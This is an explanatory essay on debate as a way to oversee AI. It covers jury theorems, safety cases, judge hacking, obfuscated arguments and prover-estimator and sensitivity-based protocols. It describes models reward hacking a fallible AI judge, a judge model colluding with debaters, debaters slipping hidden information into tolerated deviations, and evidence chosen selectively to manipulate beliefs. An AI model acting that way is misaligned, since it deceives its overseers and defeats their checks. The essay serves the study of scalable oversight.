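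The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) shows why both can happen. If nine people each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. But if a question is misleading enough to lower each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time. Even if a jury does very well on average, a debater who chooses where the debate ends could look for misleading questions.

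Misleading claims that win over a jury are harder to find when the jury is diverse. Suppose a jury has three members with different training, and any given misleading claim fools only one of them. The other two outvote her, so the dishonest debater would need a claim that fools two of them at once. If all three come from the same profession, a claim that fools one may fool the others too.

#### Evidence from panels of models

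Shared errors can reduce the value of a panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single language model did better than the majority vote of a panel of models, because the models made many of the same mistakes and the weaker ones outvoted the best. It also cites earlier research showing that people's disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another are systematic and not just noise. If so, adding people to a jury may not remove their errors about implication statements.

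Carro and colleagues also tested panels of models instructed to hold true or false general beliefs. When all the judges were copies of the same model, the majority vote after a debate was right 53.8 per cent of the time with three judges and 56.3 per cent with seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

Discussion helped only when the panels were diverse. It raised the accuracy of seven different judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. In panels of three copies, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong switched to the correct answer only 17.7 per cent of the time. The judges in the diverse panels differed in both model and assigned persona, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity mattered.

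Voting also made human judges more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiments. But the debaters had to defend fixed statements and couldn't search for a claim that would fool most of a panel. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results are about average performance, whereas Voudouris and colleagues argue that the worst case is crucial.

### The judge in a safety case

Companies may one day have to decide whether they can rely on human judgement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe to use. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection.

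One assumption they need is "good human input". In an edited version of the paper, UK AISI divides it into two claims. The first is that people's judgements have limited systematic error compared with reality. The second is that the model trained to imitate those people has limited systematic error compared with them. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training.

Trial debates could provide evidence for the first claim. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's verdicts with the truth, but people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. Where nobody knows the truth, researchers can check for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be.

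The second claim could fail if the model that imitates people's judgements deliberately misrepresents them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. This model doesn't need superhuman abilities, so developers might be able to show that it isn't capable of such a scheme. It is an open question whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge model.

UK AISI makes the task easier by excluding questions that involve value judgements. It expects less moral and emotional bias on questions about AI research, but thinks people will still sometimes reason badly. It calls getting good human input one of the most challenging parts of the argument, but is tentatively optimistic that better tools, judge selection and protocols could help.

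The argument also allows for some mistakes. It is meant to show that even if every remaining error were as harmful as possible, the agent couldn't make enough of them in one work period to cause a disaster. When the agent finishes a research paper, another version of the model holds several debates about it, and the company uses the paper only if it passes them all. Suppose a false paper has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one debate. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing five is 1 in 100,000. But if it passes one debate because the judge holds a false belief about the subject, it may pass all five for the same reason.

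### Training against a judge who can be fooled

Debaters rewarded for winning will learn whatever wins, which can include the judge's weaknesses, even if they don't set out to deceive her. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with a model as the judge. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge provides the reward.

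In one experiment, researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker, fixed model judged its answer correct. At first the answers improved. As training continued, the model's reward kept rising but fewer of its answers were right, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. This raised the best accuracy by about two percentage points, to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers.

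This worked only after they restricted the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques became much longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Like the second debater in Ideal Debate, it could win by getting the judge to reject correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error clearly.

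The main experiments averaged eight verdicts from the judge for each debate. This reduces random variation but wouldn't remove a bias that affects all eight. Developers can impose a word limit to counter a preference for long texts because they know about that preference, but they can't do the same for a weakness they haven't noticed.

Judge hacking doesn't require training. In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, picking the highest-scoring of several model-written arguments was enough to exploit the judge in some cases. These results don't show that people have the same weaknesses. But in practice, a model that imitates people would do most of the judging, and debaters could learn to exploit both the biases it copies from people and any it adds.

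### True statements chosen for their effect

A debate can also influence the judge in unwanted ways even when every statement is true and her verdict is right. Suppose she has to decide whether a bridge design is safe. One debater can prove it is safe with either of two sets of test results. One set covers only this bridge, while the other compares it with a rival firm's bridges and mentions each of their failures. Both lead to the correct verdict, but the second may also make her think badly of the rival, which could affect her choice if she later has to pick a firm for another project.

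Holland and colleagues distinguish the debater's task, which is to win, from any other aim it may pursue through its choice of arguments. They point out that many arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose the ones that also serve its other aim. It can decide which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

They study a simple version of this in the protocol where the first debater states a probability at each step. The verifier tolerates small inaccuracies. For *K* = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, so if the true probability is 0.500, the debater can report 0.501 and still survive a challenge. The debater can use these deviations to convey information unrelated to the question. Each deviation conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even though every report is within the tolerance and the verdict is correct.

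To limit this, they also let the opponent check several steps together for a persistent deviation in one direction. This gives the verifier more work and covers only the strategy they studied. Their measure is also limited to how much information the transcript contains, and they did not test whether it would change a person's mind. On that question, they cite another 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues, which found that language models can manipulate beliefs through how they use evidence, without directly making false claims.

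## Can the verdict be wrong although the judge checked the last claim correctly?

The verdict can be wrong even when the judge checks the last claim correctly, if the second debater doesn't know which statement is false. It may then point to a true statement, which the judge correctly accepts, and the first debater wins with a false answer. In Ideal Debate, the second debater points to a false statement at every step and a judge who makes no mistakes rejects the last one, so a false answer always loses.

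*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, which are long and have only a few false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but neither can feasibly find the step that makes it wrong.

If a claim has *q* subclaims, one of which is false, and the honest debater cannot tell which, it picks the false one with probability 1/*q*. If the dishonest debater splits each subclaim in the same way, the chance that the honest debater picks the false subclaim in all *d* rounds is 1/*q*ᵈ. With ten subclaims and four rounds, the dishonest debater wins 9,999 debates out of 10,000, even though the judge is right about the final statement every time.

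### A number that is too hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Some encryption is secure only because such numbers are too hard to factor. But a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding a factor.

One simple test uses the fact that if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests can do the same for numbers with hundreds of digits.

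Now suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor no larger than its square root, so she chooses some number *X* in that range and argues:

- no number from 2 to *X* divides RSA-2048;
- no number from *X* + 1 to its square root divides RSA-2048;
- these two statements imply that RSA-2048 is prime.

Bob has run the test and knows that one of the first two statements is false. If he could always tell which, he could find the factor by repeating the process, but nobody knows a feasible way to do that, so he guesses. After about a thousand halvings, the debate ends on Alice's claim that one particular number doesn't divide RSA-2048. The judge does the division and finds that she is right about that claim.

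A debater with unlimited computing power would factor the number. Harth gives both debaters this power, so the problem can't arise in his model. The problem also doesn't depend on how difficult the final statement is, because the judge can verify every possible ending of Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob can give a proof that the primality test works and explain to the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake is therefore evidence for Bob's proof, even though Bob's failure to find a factor isn't evidence for Alice's claim. They worry more about arguments for which Bob can't explain this difference in difficulty.

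### Debates about physics

They came across such arguments when they tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. In the examples they published, they saw no easier way to find the flaw than looking at every statement.

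Such arguments are easy to build. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater can choose a claim *A* that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, then argue that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. In Harth's terms, *A* is the premise and "*A* implies *F*" is the implication statement. If *A* is true, the implication is false, because a true claim can't imply a false one. If *A* is false, the implication counts as true in standard logic, so only the premise is false. Either way, exactly one of the two is false, and neither debater can tell which.

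The debater can defend each of these statements in a similar way, using a new uncertain claim each time. Ten rounds produce 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. In an ordinary debate, *A* must also sound like something an honest debater would say. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong.

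The judge can't reject every argument with many steps, because honest arguments often have many steps too. Some of the honest arguments the researchers wrote out already had around 30 statements when less than half of the tree was complete. To side with the honest debater at the bottom of the tree, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

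Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one debater say that it is very unlikely to contain a flaw and the other say that there is one somewhere. The steps she checks are all true in the honest argument and almost all true in the dishonest one. An expert may know from long experience which argument to distrust but be unable to put this experience into steps that a layperson can verify.

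These debates show that people can build such arguments, but not how often they would win. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The questions also all came from physics, where many small calculations have to fit together.

They concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking its steps at random would expose a bad one. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if it is robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are false. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind, and that iterated amplification faces the same limit. Later debate protocols are attempts to use both kinds.

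### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), Alice must write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, as he did with the gates of a logical circuit, and the judge checks it using only the earlier steps it depends on.

Bob can now check the steps one by one instead of guessing, and he will find any error in the argument. Alice would need more lines than she could ever write to argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out every possible factor, whereas the honest argument that it is not prime is short.

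If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, so winning the debate isn't much harder than finding the answer. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on *T*.

One example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person checks a few sentences instead of the whole contract. In another example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the person may only have to decide whether one study has a clear methodological flaw. In both cases, the person's task is much like checking the final statement in Ideal Debate, but in Ideal Debate Alice has no further moves. If a step is too hard for the judge, Alice should have broken it down before the debate began.

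The drawback is that an argument people can check has to exist, and Alice has to be able to write all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable version of a computation can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own version is short. For a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was originally attractive because the debaters could follow one branch of an argument that was too large to write out in full.

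### Letting Bob say that he isn't sure

A reviewer who is given a program with all its logic in one giant function may be confident that it contains bugs without knowing where they are. In the debates so far, this would not help Bob, because he has to point to an error. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which he can express his doubt as probabilities, and Alice has to show that they are wrong.

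In the revised version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This also determines a probability for each subclaim.
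4. A program draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, Alice again says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and a person judges the claim directly. Alice's gain or loss is the gap between the person's answer and Bob's estimate.

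Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate. Whatever she gains, Bob loses. The stakes grow each round, so the human's judgement, which comes last, counts most.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 99 per cent likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. She then picks a subclaim and says that 99 per cent is too low. If the judge checks that subclaim next, Alice has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 0.99, so on average she gains nothing.

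The judge will probably accept the subclaim, just as she accepted the final statement about RSA-2048. But this no longer means Alice wins with her false answer, because Bob expected the subclaim to be true and so loses almost nothing.

### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob can use the same estimates against an honest argument. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them, he can say the conclusion is false and each subclaim is 99 per cent likely. Alice knows he is wrong, but each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains very little by proving it. To win reliably, she needs an argument that still holds if it contains one small error.

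Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the errors are spread over the subclaims. With 100 subclaims that all have to be true, each might be wrong 1 per cent of the time, but never two at once. The conclusion would then always be wrong, so ρ is 100.

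An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. This caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected. The new definition uses each subclaim's overall probability.

In one example, Alice claims that most studies support the use of a drug. Suppose 66 of 99 studies are favourable. The majority disappears only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. If 17 of them, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 17/66 chance of being wrong, or about 26 per cent. Alice's claim is then certainly wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies are favourable, one mistake is enough to remove the majority.

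| What the conclusion depends on | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 studies in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 studies in favour | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims being true | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

The last column matters when Alice splits the claim, then a subclaim, and then one of that subclaim's parts. Errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

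#### What the theorem guarantees

The first guarantee, completeness, protects an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim that might come up and all her splits are ρ-stable, her expected payoff after *d* levels of splitting is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob saves 1/256 if he says at the start that a true answer is certainly false, because Alice would otherwise have received that amount. But to keep his later estimates consistent with this lie, he must be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim at the next level, then by at least 1/16, then by at least 1/64. The human then judges the last subclaim at full stakes, which exposes the error, and Bob loses 1/64, four times what he saved. If he starts telling the truth sooner, his estimates contradict each other and he loses at that point instead.

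The second guarantee, soundness, limits what Alice can gain by lying. For any strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can reduce by computing more. If she is always wrong, she gets at most η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and neither debater can answer the subclaims. Stability is needed only for honest arguments to succeed, so an unstable argument may lead to the rejection of a true answer but won't help a lie.

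Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice does best in training if she learns to answer almost all questions correctly. This result is about averages over many debates, and they do not prove that the judge can tell who is right in any particular one.

#### Can Bob really do this?

The theorem requires only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists and isn't too large compared with Alice's. The proof constructs this strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Training would have to find a similar strategy without them. Because Bob's best reply depends on what Alice does, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

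The number of subclaims also has to be small, because Bob must give a probability for every combination. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 have more than 10²⁹. Alice would therefore have to divide the 99 studies into small groups first, which adds levels and can make the argument less stable.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on the 2025 overview, Irving explained that the two should be the same model or similar ones. A much stronger Alice might hide a flaw that Bob couldn't find.

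#### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview, she wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. The difficulty had always been to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated excludes the dishonest ones, but it also excludes those honest ones.

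She also pointed out that the 2025 definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors can add up, including proofs in which every step must be right. The revised theorem covers such proofs, but with ρ equal to the number of steps in each split, so the protocol does no better than picking steps at random.

A proof assistant such as Lean could help with mathematical claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for subclaims that rest on many uncertain observations. Barnes thought the human debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Nobody knows yet how often an honest debater could do this. Jacob Pfau proposed a test in which debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see and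 argue about whether it uses a certain theorem.

### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in the subclaims. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice splits that one. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

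Bob doesn't have to find the error or estimate any probabilities. If Alice falsely claims that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so he has at least a 26 per cent chance of picking one of them at random. If she claims exactly 50, he can win without checking any study by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels with 66 of 99 in favour, this minimum is 1 in 59. If people repeat the debate 174 times and reject the answer as soon as Alice loses, they will miss a false answer less than 5 per cent of the time. With 50 of 99 in favour, they would have to repeat it about 374,000 times.

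This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and because honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob can follow the same simple rule against any opponent, which should make training easier. An honest Alice always wins if she knows the answers and can find splits that are stable enough.

The paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. If each step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ answers. In the example with 174 debates, it needs at least 53 answers. A checker could get around this limit for a computer program by reading the code, but the authors think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

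#### What the human still has to check

Each of the 174 debates ends with a human judgement, which the theory assumes is always right. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true claims, a correct answer survives all 174 debates only 17 per cent of the time. So she should not reject a claim just because she is slightly unsure of it, as the judge in Ideal Debate does. If three such judges vote on each claim and their errors are independent, a correct answer survives about 95 per cent of the time.

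The last claim may also be hard to judge. In the paper's main example, an AI agent has done a research project in social science and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. Each subclaim has the form "this published paper is correct and supports the assumption". A person would have to evaluate a whole paper to judge such a subclaim directly, so Alice should split that subclaim further.

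People also have to accept the rule that combines the subclaims. Here, the rule is that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers support it. In Harth's terms, this is an implication statement. In Ideal Debate, the second debater could dispute it, but in this case everyone agrees on the rule before the debate starts. The paper assumes that a person can easily verify that the rule gives the right answer when the answers to all the subclaims are right.

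This assumption can fail even if the debaters and the judge do everything right. Suppose 66 of the 99 published papers support the assumption and all of them are correct, but researchers rarely publish results that go against it. Whichever paper Bob picks, Alice's answer is right and the judge confirms it, but the conclusion may still be false.

Alice could open this to dispute by first splitting her claim into two subclaims, that most published papers support the assumption and that the published papers are representative of all the research. Both have to be true, so ρ is 2 for this split, and the extra level roughly doubles the number of debates needed. Bob will then sometimes pick the second subclaim, and someone will have to judge whether the missing research would have changed the result.
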